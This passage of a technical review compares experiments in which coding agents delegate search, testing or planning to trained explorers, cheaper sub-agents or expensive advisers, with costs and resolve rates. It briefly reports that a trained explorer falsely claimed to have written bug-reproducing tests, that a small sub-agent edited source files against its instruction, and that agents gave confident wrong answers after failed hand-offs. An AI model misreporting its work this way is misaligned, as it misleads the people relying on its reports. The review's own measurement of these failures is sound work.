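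| GPT-5.4 | Pro | 46.0 | 51.5 (−14%) | 48.5 (−14%) |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-QA | 81.3 | 81.4 (−60%) | 82.0 (−50%) |
| GLM-5.1 | Multilingual | 72.3 | 73.3 (−21%) | 73.7 (−22%) |
| GLM-5.1 | Pro | 17.5 | 18.0 (−13%) | 22.5 (−18%) |
| GLM-5.1 | SWE-QA | 72.7 | 73.4 (−38%) | 73.5 (−25%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.3 (−12%) | 78.3 (−11%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Pro | 31.0 | 32.0 (−14%) | 33.5 (−9%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | SWE-QA | 71.6 | 73.0 (−29%) | 72.6 (−26%) |

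The headline figures from Zhang and colleagues, gains of up to 5.5 points and token reductions of up to 60 percent, come from GPT-5.4 exploring for itself. With a trained explorer, the largest gain was 5.0 points and the largest token reduction was 51 percent.

Many of the gains are small. No explorer raised a SWE-QA score by more than 1.4 points. Kimi-K2.6 gained nothing on Multilingual when it served as its own explorer, and it lost a point with a 4-billion-parameter explorer that had gone through only the first training stage. The largest gain, 5.5 points on Pro, is 11 tasks out of 200. The more persuasive evidence is that scores rose in 34 of the 36 combinations of main model, benchmark and explorer. But these 36 scores were compared against only nine runs without an explorer, so one unlucky run among the nine would make four explorers look better.

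As an explorer, the trained model in the table scored higher than the frontier model in seven of nine comparisons but saved more of the main agent's tokens in only four. On SWE-QA, the frontier model saved more tokens every time. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving the search into a separate conversation, whichever model does the searching. The small model's clear advantage is its lower price. The comparison does not show how much of the end-to-end gain comes from training, because no main agent worked with an untrained small explorer.

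Some of the token savings may also have come from GPT-5.4's prompt, which limited it to reading 80 lines at a time and barred it from rereading a passage. Such rules save tokens by themselves, so the whole difference can be attributed to the explorer only if the runs without it followed the same rules.

Two of the recorded tasks show how the explorer can reduce or increase token use. In the first, short command-line flags failed to override a setting in a program called bat. The explorer returned five line ranges in three files, and the main agent used 230,000 tokens instead of 857,000. The second task was a page-reloading bug in the website generator Hugo. The explorer returned a broad list that included many paths from an unrelated tool. The main agent fixed the bug, but it kept searching by itself, making 170 reads and searches instead of 83 and using 3.6 million tokens instead of 2.0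 million.

### CodeGrep and imprecise results

Chen and colleagues tested CodeGrep on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with the coding agent OpenHands running on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They put CodeGrep's list of files into the prompt before the agent started, so the main agent did not write a brief or decide whether to delegate.

With CodeGrep, the agent solved 135 tasks instead of 129, raising the resolve rate from 25.8 to 27.0 percent. It used an average of 514,000 tokens per solved task, down 19 percent from 631,000. Part of this drop came from a change in which tasks the agent solved. On the 96 tasks it solved both with and without CodeGrep, token use fell by 15 percent.

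Those 96 tasks also put the higher resolve rate in doubt. They imply that the agent solved 39 tasks only with CodeGrep and 33 only without it. If each of these 72 tasks were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time, so the resolve rate is less well supported than the token savings.

Chen and colleagues compared CodeGrep with two ordinary search methods. BM25 ranks files by the words they share with the issue. Jina, a type of model used for search indexes, ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the issue. They also tested three versions of CodeGrep, each trained with a different reward.

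| Source of the files | Precision | Recall | Resolve rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 0.375 | 0.386 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina | 0.445 | 0.468 | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 1 | 0.641 | 0.486 | 27.0% | 627,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 2 | 0.589 | 0.483 | 26.6% | 584,000 |
| CodeGrep, version 3 | 0.677 | 0.435 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

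With BM25, the agent solved three fewer tasks and used 39 percent more tokens on the 94 tasks that it solved both with and without BM25. A poor list of files can thus use more tokens than no list. Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes worthwhile somewhere between a precision of 0.45 and 0.68. The final CodeGrep has lower recall than Jina but saves more tokens, which fits their view that precision matters most.

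The exact threshold is much less certain because it is based on three search methods and one main agent, and the other versions of CodeGrep do not fit it well. Version 1 had a precision of 0.641 and saved almost nothing, while version 2, at 0.589, saved about as much as Jina did at 0.445. The precision figures also come from a separate set of tasks, whose reference files Chen and colleagues chose in much the same way as CodeGrep's training data.

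The three versions show how much the reward matters. The reward for versions 1 and 2 averaged a file score and a line-range score. Chen and colleagues dropped line ranges from version 3 because OpenHands' editing tool used only the file paths. In their tests, version 3 found files more precisely and finished in an average of 2.3 turns, down from 3.8 for version 1. FastContext's main agent does read the listed line ranges, so rewarding them makes sense there.

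One task shows where the savings come from. In Django, a web framework, adding a certain kind of database field caused a crash with SQLite. Without CodeGrep, the agent searched for "oauth2", a word from the bug report's example that is unrelated to Django's own code, and gave up after 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens. When CodeGrep supplied three candidate files, one of which contained the fault, the agent fixed the bug in 15 actions and 307,000 tokens.

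### An ordinary terminal as the only tool

Many earlier explorers relied on special tools, such as a map of which functions call which others. These tools usually need separate software for each programming language. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) gave their models only a standard Unix terminal and a way to submit the answer.

They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, using a reward that adds the F1 scores for files, modules (mostly classes) and functions. At first the 14-billion-parameter model often used up its turns without answering, so they added a reward for finishing on exactly the last permitted turn. Rewarding parallel tool calls hurt performance, so they asked for parallel calls in the prompt instead. FastContext used a similar bonus for parallel calls without obvious harm, so the bonus's effect probably depends on the rest of the training.

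As training went on, the largest model stopped using most commands and came to rely on ripgrep, which searches text quickly, and sed, which it used to print chosen lines of a file.

On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 68.6 for files and 40.3 for functions. RepoNavigator, a trained model more than twice as large with a tool for jumping to definitions, scored 67.8 and 34.1. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, RepoNavigator was ahead for files, 57.6 to 53.6, but behind for functions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better with the terminal than with RepoNavigator's tool, especially for functions, where it scored 61.8 compared with 43.6. A terminal is therefore enough for competitive results, and it may be the better choice for a frontier model.

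The frontier models searched better than CodeScout. Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0 for files and GPT-5 scored 78.2 after Sutawika and colleagues added a reminder to submit an answer before the last turn. Both scored below 4 without it. The newer GPT-5.4 scored only 72.3 on the same benchmark with FastContext's tools. FastContext's small model nearly matched GPT-5.4 with those tools, but a frontier model with a better setup can probably search more accurately than either.

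For very small models, a terminal may not be the best tool. Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, trained models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, some with text search only and some with an added index that finds code by meaning. On a benchmark in seven programming languages, the index raised the file score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 17.0 points before training, 11.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.8 after reinforcement learning. Training evidently taught the model to guess better search terms. The index still cut the explorer's own tokens by 29 percent after training. But text search was better at finding functions in Python projects, with a score of 25.1 against 9.5. (A later section compares indexes with sub-agents as alternatives.)

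Lasbordes and colleagues also tested a reward that favours recall, with β = 2. On Python issues, the model found a few more relevant files than with an F1 reward, but it also listed many more irrelevant ones. Recall rose from 72.7 to 75.8 percent, while precision fell from 64.8 to 47.0 percent.

An explorer can also open the right code and then leave it out of its answer. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *A²Agent* that this happens often. They rewarded their model in each turn for finding new locations, and at the end for the share of those locations it included in its answer. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 for files, against 68.5 for the CodeScout model of the same size. The gain came from recall, which rose from 68 to 77 percent. Their model also had six specialised tools, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

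### The explorer's bill, stronger models and longer sessions

FastContext's main results leave out the tokens that the explorer uses. Zhang and colleagues did count them for one set of runs, which paired GPT-5.4 with the trained 4-billion-parameter explorer on Multilingual. The main agent called the explorer 162 times in 300 tasks, and the explorer processed 22.6 million tokens, or about 139,000 per call. The main agent's token use fell by 26 percent, but total use, including the explorer's, fell by only about 10 percent.

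At $0.20 per million, the explorer's tokens cost only $4.52, and the total cost fell from $282 to $213, or 24 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' estimate, the main agent's cost falls in exact proportion to its tokens. But cached tokens are discounted, so the real saving depends on how many of the avoided tokens were cached. The estimate also excludes the cost of training, which took 27 hours on eight high-end graphics processors for each version of CodeGrep. A team that uses a published model doesn't have to pay for training.

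NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, counted the explorer's computing cost from the start. In their SuperScout system, the explorer, a trained 7-billion-parameter model, searches the code and writes a report of about a page. The system then chooses one of four larger models to fix the bug. On 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it solved 159 at $0.23 per solved task. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four when used alone, solved 158 at $1.27 each. The explorer cost $1.13 for the whole test. Always giving the same report to the cheapest of the four models worked equally well, so most of the saving came from using a cheaper model for the fix.

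Besides reporting locations, the explorer tried to write a test that reproduces the bug, but most of its claims to have succeeded were false. NS and colleagues therefore ran each test before passing on the report and removed the claims that failed the check.

A strong main model may gain less from an explorer than a weaker one. In a separate comparison on 99 tasks, SuperScout's reports seemed to help the three cheaper models and slightly hurt the strongest, though the sample is too small to be sure. Sutawika and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave CodeScout's answers to two main models. A 4-billion-parameter model's resolve rate rose from 13.4 to 17.2 percent, while a 30-billion-parameter coding model's rose only from 45.2 to 46.0 percent.

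Both models also received the exact locations from the known fix. The larger model then solved 52.0 percent, a gain of 6.8 points, compared with 0.8 points from CodeScout. A strong main model needs a very accurate explorer, because it can already find most of what a mediocre explorer would. FastContext's gains with GPT-5.4 suggest that explorers can still help fairly strong models, but none of these experiments used a current frontier model as the main agent.

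The coding benchmarks also start each task with an empty conversation and end it after one issue, whereas developers often keep a session open through many requests. Keeping search results out of the conversation could save more tokens in a long session. But an explorer's line ranges go out of date as the main agent edits the files, and code that was irrelevant to the first request may matter for the fifth. The main agent would then have to search again or rely on line ranges chosen for an earlier request.

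## Experiments that give routine work to a cheaper model

The explorers in the previous section were trained to search code. Gu and Lin gave small models a wider range of routine work, including reproducing bugs and running tests, without training them for it. In their harness, Delegent, a frontier model leads each task and writes the code.

### How Delegent divides the work

Delegent runs an unmodified copy of Claude Code and places a relay program between it and the models. Every request from Claude Code names a model, and the relay uses that name to send the main agent's requests to the frontier model and sub-agents' requests to the small model. The small model also handles the minor jobs that Claude Code normally gives to a cheap auxiliary model. The relay doesn't have to estimate how hard a request is, because the main agent has already decided what to delegate.

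In most runs the frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The small model was either Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, with 27 billion parameters, or MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2 billion and fits on a laptop.

According to a short instruction in the CLAUDE.md file, sub-agents are cheap, and the cheapest plan is the one in which the main agent takes the fewest steps itself. The main agent should delegate investigation and verification, but the rule for code changes is "Make the code changes yourself." It should ask for reports of at most 150 words, with file paths, line numbers and exact error messages. It should start independent sub-agents together, wait for their reports and keep no formal task list. Because reports can be wrong, it should check any fact that its fix depends on.

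One task was to add module-loading options to the interpreter for ABS, a small programming language. Sol first instructed a sub-agent to inspect the module loader, its cache and its tests without editing anything, and to name the functions to change and the test commands to run.

### Cost and tasks solved

Gu and Lin used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 75 from SWE-bench Pro and 50 from DeepSWE, a collection of long programming tasks. The baseline was Claude Code with its usual sub-agents, all running on Sol. Every system used prompt caching, so the savings are in addition to those from caching and ordinary delegation.

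| Task set | Sub-agents run on | Solved | Sol's cost per task | Total cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | Sol | 46 | $0.24 | 100% |
| | Qwen, 27B | 46 | $0.11 | 57% |
| | MiniCPM, 2B | 47 | $0.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | Sol | 63 | $0.62 | 100% |
| | Qwen, 27B | 63 | $0.23 | 43% |
| | MiniCPM, 2B | 62 | $0.27 | – |
| DeepSWE (50) | Sol | 29 | $2.11 | 100% |
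| | Qwen, 27B | 29 | $0.70 | 38% |
| | MiniCPM, 2B | 30 | $0.71 | – |

The last column includes the cost of Qwen at a commercial provider's prices. On DeepSWE, Qwen adds about 10 cents per task. No provider sells access to MiniCPM5-2B, so its total is blank.

Delegation saved more on longer tasks. When Sol alone needed fewer than 25 requests, delegation typically reduced a task's cost to about 60 percent of the cost with Sol alone, but 11 percent of these tasks became more expensive. When Sol alone needed more than 200 requests, delegation reduced the cost to about a quarter.

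Delegent also handled 694 questions from five search datasets, with Qwen searching the documents and returning quotations as evidence. The harness checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited document. Sol answered 663 questions correctly both with and without Qwen, but with Qwen its cost fell to 41 percent of what it was alone. The saving was 37 percent where Sol could use a command that returned just the matching lines of a file. Where the search tool returned whole documents, the saving was 69 to 75 percent, because Sol had much more to read when it worked alone.

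### The instruction and the small model

Gu and Lin then varied the instruction and the sub-agents' model separately on the 50 DeepSWE tasks. Costs in this table are Sol's charges only, relative to the baseline.

| Sub-agents run on | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 29 solved, 100% | 34 solved, 60% |
| Qwen, 27B | 28 solved, 55% | 29 solved, 33% |
| MiniCPM, 2B | 22 solved, 51% | 30 solved, 34% |

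The instruction alone cut the cost to 60 percent of the original, and switching the sub-agents to Qwen then cut it to 33 percent, so Gu and Lin credit the instruction with about three fifths of the saving. But the split depends on which change is made first. Switching to Qwen first saves 45 percentage points and adding the instruction saves another 22, which would credit Qwen with two thirds of the saving. Either change is worth making on its own, and the instruction doesn't require a second model.

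With both changes, Sol took about half as many turns in the main conversation. It ran the tests once or twice per task instead of about eight times, and it dropped nearly all of the 23 calls it had used for task lists and messages to sub-agents. Some of the extra turns, test runs and calls may have come from running Sol in Claude Code, a harness built for another company's models. If so, the instruction could save less in Codex.

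The instruction mattered most with the 2-billion-parameter model. Without it, the team solved 22 tasks, seven fewer than Sol alone. Gu and Lin attribute this to the instruction keeping the main coding work with the frontier model. That is plausible, but the instruction also requires short reports and checks on important facts, and they did not test these rules separately. Chance could also explain part of a difference this size on 50 tasks.

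### Why a model that solves nothing alone can still help

On 30 DeepSWE tasks that the small models attempted alone, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM none. As sub-agents they were almost equally useful.

A sub-agent's job is much shorter than the whole task. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes would complete a 100-step task about 5 percent of the time, but a five-step search about 86 percent of the time. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, but short jobs still have an advantage.

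The delegated work is also fairly easy to check. For each DeepSWE task, Qwen's sub-agents made about 24 code searches, read about 30 files or parts of files and ran the tests 12 times. If a report names a function and a line number, Sol can check it by opening that one place. MiniCPM needed 106 requests per task compared with Qwen's 82, but extra requests to a 2-billion-parameter model cost very little.

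MiniCPM also edited source files in 9 of the 50 tasks, although the instruction left code changes to the main agent. Delegent's coding sub-agents had Claude Code's default tools. Giving each sub-agent only the tools for its role, as OpenDev does, would make such edits less likely.

### A different frontier model, slower runs and the choice of tasks

The saving was much smaller with Claude Opus 5.5, whose cost on DeepSWE fell only to 69 percent of what it was when Opus worked alone. Sol works in a long loop of editing, testing and fixing, and it handed about 94 turns per task to the small model. Opus reads and plans before it edits. It needed only 18 turns when working alone, so it had less to hand over and delegated about 21 turns per task. Its briefs were also longer, at about 130 words compared with Sol's 45. On the ABS task, Opus requested details such as the name of the module cache and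 the type of its keys.

Delegation also made the work slower. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with Qwen and 25 without, and short SWE-bench Verified tasks took about twice as long. The delay depends mainly on the hardware that runs the small model. It matters more to a developer waiting for an answer than to a team running tasks overnight.

Across the three coding sets, Sol solved 138 of 175 tasks without a small model, 138 with Qwen and 139 with MiniCPM. A large loss of quality is therefore unlikely, but 175 tasks are too few to exclude a loss of a few percentage points. Gu and Lin also used only tasks that every system had finished without an infrastructure failure. If the small model's server failed more often on long runs, this selection would have removed some of the tasks on which delegation was most likely to cause trouble.

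### Cheap planners and cheap implementers

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) looks for the best way to spend more to get a better result, whereas Delegent aims to get the same result for less. The experiments used ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation but no source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The main agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and could send work to sub-agents on Luna, a much cheaper model in the same family. In separate runs on 200 tasks, Samway and colleagues told the main agent to use sub-agents only for planning, only for implementation or only for verification.

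Adding planners that ran on Luna, the cheaper model, to a Sol main agent achieved 47.5 percent of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9 percent of the added cost. With 16 Luna planners, the team came within 1.4 points of a five-agent all-Sol team and cost 70 percent less. Luna made almost no difference as a verifier. When it was the implementer, the team scored lower than Sol working alone and cost more.

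The planners mostly investigated the original program, running it on different inputs and describing its behaviour before the main agent wrote any code. Delegent's sub-agents do similar work, so both experiments indicate that a cheap model can collect facts for a frontier model to use.

A cheap model is a worse choice for planning when the planner has to decide how to solve the problem. In *DCAS* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter coding model solved 42.8 percent of tasks without a plan, 48.2 percent with its own plan and 57.8 percent with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also reports that larger planners generally led to better code.

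Verification also differed between the two experiments. Delegent's sub-agents could usually run a project's existing tests, but ProgramBench supplies none, so Luna had to work out what to test. The best stage to delegate also depends on the task. Samway and colleagues found that delegating implementation helped most on 16 Python libraries whose file layout and function outlines were already in place.

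*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) tested cheap models as implementers on small TypeScript tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led the work and passed the coding to a local model with about 30 billion parameters. In the first experiment, Opus alone succeeded in all 15 runs, at $0.136 per success. When a Qwen model wrote the code, 12 of 15 runs succeeded, and Opus's cost per success rose to $0.214, excluding the local model's cost. The second experiment set harder rules for the returned code. Opus alone succeeded in all 45 runs. With Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 as the implementer, 12 of 45 runs succeeded, and Opus's cost per success was 8.6 times what it was when Opus worked alone. No runs succeeded with Qwen as the implementer.

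The second experiment probably understates the small models' coding ability. The harness rejected code if it changed the name of a function's parameter, even by dropping an underscore. Jain later ran the hidden tests on 36 pieces of code rejected only for a missing underscore, and 19 passed. The higher cost is harder to dismiss. Even when failed sessions are counted, Opus cost $0.35 per session with Nemotron and $0.15 alone. Opus had to specify and review the delegated work, and a 15-cent task leaves little room for savings.

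The Decoder reports that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 with cheaper Sonnet 5 sub-agents reached 96 percent of Fable's score on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, for 46 percent of the cost. Lance Martin of Anthropic tried the same pairing on an easier subset, according to *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a blog post by Claude Fast, which sells add-ons for Claude Code. Those questions needed about one eighty-fifth as much reading, and delegation added 60 percent to the cost without improving the results.

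### Using past runs to decide what to delegate

Delegent uses the same instruction for every project. Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing* (a different Jain), instead derive the guidance from past runs. Both models first complete several tasks alone. A language model then sorts their steps into categories, such as database design or verification, and another judges how well each model did in each category. The method calculates

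D = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk

where the saving is the fraction by which the cheaper model reduces the cost, and the risk is the average of its mean and worst drops in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user chooses δ, and a higher value favours saving money. The main agent's prompt recommends delegating a category if D is at least 0.15 and keeping it if D is at most −0.15. In between, the main agent decides.

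The main test used ViBench, in which agents build web applications. GLM 5.2 led the work, with the cheaper MiniMax M3 as its sub-agent. The table gives averages over ten applications and three runs.

| System | Score | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 alone | 70.2 | $0.83 |
| GLM 5.2 alone, with a list of the categories | 68.9 | $0.50 |
| Delegation without guidance | 75.6 | $0.59 |
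| Delegation with guidance, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 | $0.67 |

At the best-scoring setting, no quality measurement could have ruled out delegating a category. The smallest saving was 61 percent, so even at the maximum risk of 1, D would be 0.75 × 0.61 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.21, which is above the threshold. The method always reserves planning and wrapping up for the main agent, and it left one category open because the measurements were uncertain. It assigned the other six to the cheaper model. The improvement over unguided delegation therefore seems to come from encouraging the main agent to delegate more.

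Listing the categories in the main agent's prompt cut costs by 40 percent, with only a small drop in score. Delegent's instruction produced the same percentage saving without a small model, so better instructions are worth trying before adding a second model.

The benefits varied with the models and tasks. In a single run of ViBench, when GPT-6.1 Sol led the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the pair cost 37 percent as much as Sol alone but scored 5.2 points lower. On 23 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, each attempted twice, the pair cost about the same as Sol alone and passed 28 of 46 attempts, compared with Sol's 25. Luna took 86 percent of the pair's turns, although it passed only 4 attempts when run alone.

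### A cheap main agent with an expensive adviser

Developers can also reverse the roles, so that a cheap model does the task and asks a frontier model for advice. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a tool for this, and the cheaper model decides when to call it. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the adviser reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or correction, usually 400 to 700 tokens long. It can't use tools or edit the code. When the adviser is the newest Opus model, the advice is encrypted, so the developer's software can't read it.

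The adviser's output is short, but its input can be expensive. At the Opus 5.5 prices in Jain's experiments, reading a 50,000-token conversation costs 20 cents, while 1,600 tokens of reasoning and advice cost about 3 cents. Anthropic recommends caching the adviser's input only when a conversation will include at least three calls to the adviser.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Anthropic found that advice from Opus 4.6 raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.7 percentage points and reduced the cost per task by 11.9 percent. However, Sonnet used extended reasoning only when working alone, which may explain part of the saving. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 5 advised by Fable 5 reached about 92 percent of Fable's score on SWE-bench Pro for 63 percent of the cost.

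Timing matters a great deal. In Anthropic's tests, prompting the cheaper model to ask for advice on its second turn went with a 3-to-4-point drop in performance on work where it would normally have waited until at least the seventh. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, trained a separate controller to choose the moment. It looks at how far the work has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error and whether the adviser has already helped. During training, each run earns

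Y − κN

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, N is the number of consultations and κ is a small penalty for each one.

The experiment used 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three runs per condition. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the advice.

| Who did the work, and when advice came | Solved | Cost relative to Pro alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0% | 25% |
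| Flash, with advice at random moments | 28.0% | 38% |
| Flash, with advice at the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% | 47% |
| Flash, with advice when the controller chose | 48.0% | 48% |
| Pro alone | 62.0% | 100% |

The three advised systems consulted Pro about equally often, between 2.5 and 2.8 times per task, so the differences between them came mostly from timing. The controller made more than half of its calls just before Flash submitted its final answer. When the system's own coordinating agent decided when to consult Pro, it asked only 0.41 times per task, usually late, and the system solved 29.3 percent of tasks.

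Even with well-timed advice from Pro, Flash solved 14 percentage points fewer tasks than Pro did alone, although Pro alone cost about 60 percent more per solved task than Flash with the controller. In 58 percent of the controller's remaining failures, the main problem was that Flash did not act on relevant advice it had received.

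## Experiments in which sub-agents lost accuracy or mostly added cost

With Delegent and most of the trained explorers, the main agent delegated work without solving noticeably fewer tasks. Two studies from the second half of 2026 had worse results. In one, agents answered fewer questions correctly when they delegated the searching. In the other, sub-agents raised scores slightly but multiplied the cost. Both results are relevant to an objection developers had raised since 2025.

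### Lost context and conflicting decisions

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025. *Context Engineering* (2025), a commentary on the essay, quotes its two principles. The first is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the complete record of what an agent has read and done. The second is that every action carries unstated decisions, which cause trouble when they conflict. Giving a sub-agent only a short brief breaks the first principle, and sub-agents that write code at the same time can easily make conflicting decisions.

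In Yan's example, from a session recounted in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), two sub-agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Even if both sub-agents followed their briefs, the background might look like a Mario game and the bird might belong to a different game. In the login example, one sub-agent might store a token's expiry time in seconds while another reads it as milliseconds, because neither brief mentioned units.

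Giving each sub-agent the main agent's full history helps with the missing context, but sub-agents working in parallel still can't see each other's choices. Yan preferred agents that work one after another, each with the full history of the earlier work. That history soon fills the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it. Yan was more in favour of sub-agents that only read code, although they can return contradictory findings, which the main agent must resolve without having seen the evidence. Within days of Yan's essay, Harrison Chase of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, made a similar distinction in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025). He argued that systems that mostly read are easier to build than those that mostly write.

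Cognition has since changed its products more than its view of multi-agent systems. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) introduced a coordinating Devin that divides a large task among other Devins, each in its own virtual machine, and resolves conflicts between their results. The next month, Yan published a follow-up to the essay. According to the summary on Cognition's blog, a narrower class of multi-agent system now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". This means that one agent makes all the changes, while the others investigate, advise or review. The managed Devins change code in parallel, so this rule can only apply within each piece of a large task.

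ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises the follow-up, in which Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58 percent of them severe. The reviewer sees only the changed code and whatever it looks up for itself, not Devin's full trace. Cognition's reasons are that a model makes better decisions with a shorter context, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions can question a mistake in them. Devin, which has the full history, then decides which of the reported bugs to act on. The figures are Cognition's own, and without results for a reviewer that shares Devin's history, they don't show that withholding it helps.

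The old problem remains in the larger systems. ZenML lists among Cognition's open questions how one sub-agent can tell the others about a discovery that should change their work. Cognition has nevertheless kept extending the approach with Devin Bots, which oversee software projects for days or weeks (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*).

### A search index against delegated searching

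If Yan is right, delegation should be safest when the sub-agent only reads. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, using 720 questions from the SWE-QA benchmark about 15 Python projects. Examples include how a class checks its input and where the code uses a setting.

The experiment compared two agents. The index agent could list the project's files, read a file, or query a search index, which returned ten passages of up to 500 tokens each. The delegating agent had no index. It kept a to-do list and could search by file name and text, either directly or by briefing a sub-agent, which returned a condensed result. The main agent and its sub-agents ran on the same model, and the sub-agents made 69 percent of their combined tool calls.

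Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer out of 100 against a reference answer, and 70 or more counted as correct. Three software engineers also graded 800 of the answers without knowing which agent had written them. Their majority verdict matched Sonnet's on 84 percent of them.

| Model | Correct, index | Correct, delegating | Cost per correct answer, index | Cost per correct answer, delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
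| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% | $0.32 | $0.74 |

The index agent did better with every model, but Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the overall 19-point gap. The average gap for the other three models is about 9 points. When it delegated, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests it was a poor match for this harness. It made about 45 tool calls per question, and any run that reached 80 steps or 15 minutes counted as a failure.

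The costs include every input token at full price, so prompt caching would reduce both agents' bills. Indexing all 15 projects cost 43 cents in total, which hardly affects the comparison.

### Where the delegated answers went wrong

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues then investigated why 1,621 answers had scored below 50. For each one, they gave Sonnet the question, the reference answer, the grader's reasons, the agent's answer and its sequence of tool calls. Sonnet assigned one label for what the agent had done wrong and another for what was wrong with the answer. Two researchers independently labelled 400 of the failures by hand. They agreed on the cause in 83.5 percent of cases, and their joint labels mostly matched Sonnet's.

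| Cause of the failure | Index agent | Delegating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off gave no usable result, or the main agent failed to use it | 0 | 414 (41.8%) |
| Long search never found the right code | 338 (53.6%) | 242 (24.4%) |
| Agent answered after little or no reading | 114 (18.1%) | 59 (6.0%) |
| Agent misread the right file | 108 (17.1%) | 53 (5.4%) |
| Agent got stuck in a loop | 18 (2.9%) | 134 (13.5%) |
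| Tools returned errors | 53 (8.4%) | 88 (8.9%) |
| Total | 631 | 990 |

In 91 percent of the 414 hand-off failures, the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer, most often describing the wrong part of the code. This happened about 375 times, or on 13 percent of the questions the delegating agent was asked. An agent stuck in a loop nearly always returned nothing, so the developer would at least know to try again, but an answer given after a bad hand-off looks like any other.

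Silent errors also occur without delegation. The index agent answered confidently when its search had missed the right code. Counting every cause, it gave a failing answer rather than no answer to about 19 percent of the questions, compared with 26 percent for the delegating agent.

Hand-off failures also do not explain the whole gap in accuracy. They made up 14 percent of the delegating agent's runs. If all of them had produced correct answers, the agent's success rate would have risen from 46.2 to about 60.6 percent, still below the index agent's 65.2. The term "hand-off failure" covers both a sub-agent that returns nothing useful and a main agent that ignores a good report, and the two need different remedies.

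One agent had an index and the other had sub-agents, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Testing a single agent with neither, which searched by file name and text, would have shown how much each mattered. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues say they meant to compare whole designs as developers encounter them, and that changing the tools would have turned one design into the other. That is a reasonable aim, but the 19-point difference therefore measures the choice between two products rather than the effect of handing work to a sub-agent.

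The four models are also well behind current ones. The researchers list other limits. They used a single benchmark, four models and only Python projects. Both agents used LangChain's software with its default settings, and another harness might word the briefs or condense the reports differently. Each question started a new conversation, so the test didn't measure the benefit of keeping the delegating agent's main conversation short, which is the chief purpose of the design. The projects never changed during the test, so the index never went out of date.

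The index agent's lead over the delegating agent was smaller on larger projects, but it was still 13.7 points on the largest, a mathematics library with 861,000 lines of Python. The delegating agent scored higher only on the web framework Django, by 3 points.

### Sub-agents that build whole programs

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied much larger jobs, in which sub-agents also write code. They drew 30 tasks at random from NL2Repo, where the agent writes a Python library from a specification, and 30 from ProgramBench, where it recreates a working program without its source code. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished code passes.

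Codex did every task in two setups, with one to three runs of each. In one, a single agent worked alone. In the other, a sentence in the prompt allowed the main agent to delegate "when useful". The main agent always delegated, typically to 7 to 10 sub-agents.

| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | With sub-agents | Cost relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times |
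| ProgramBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times |
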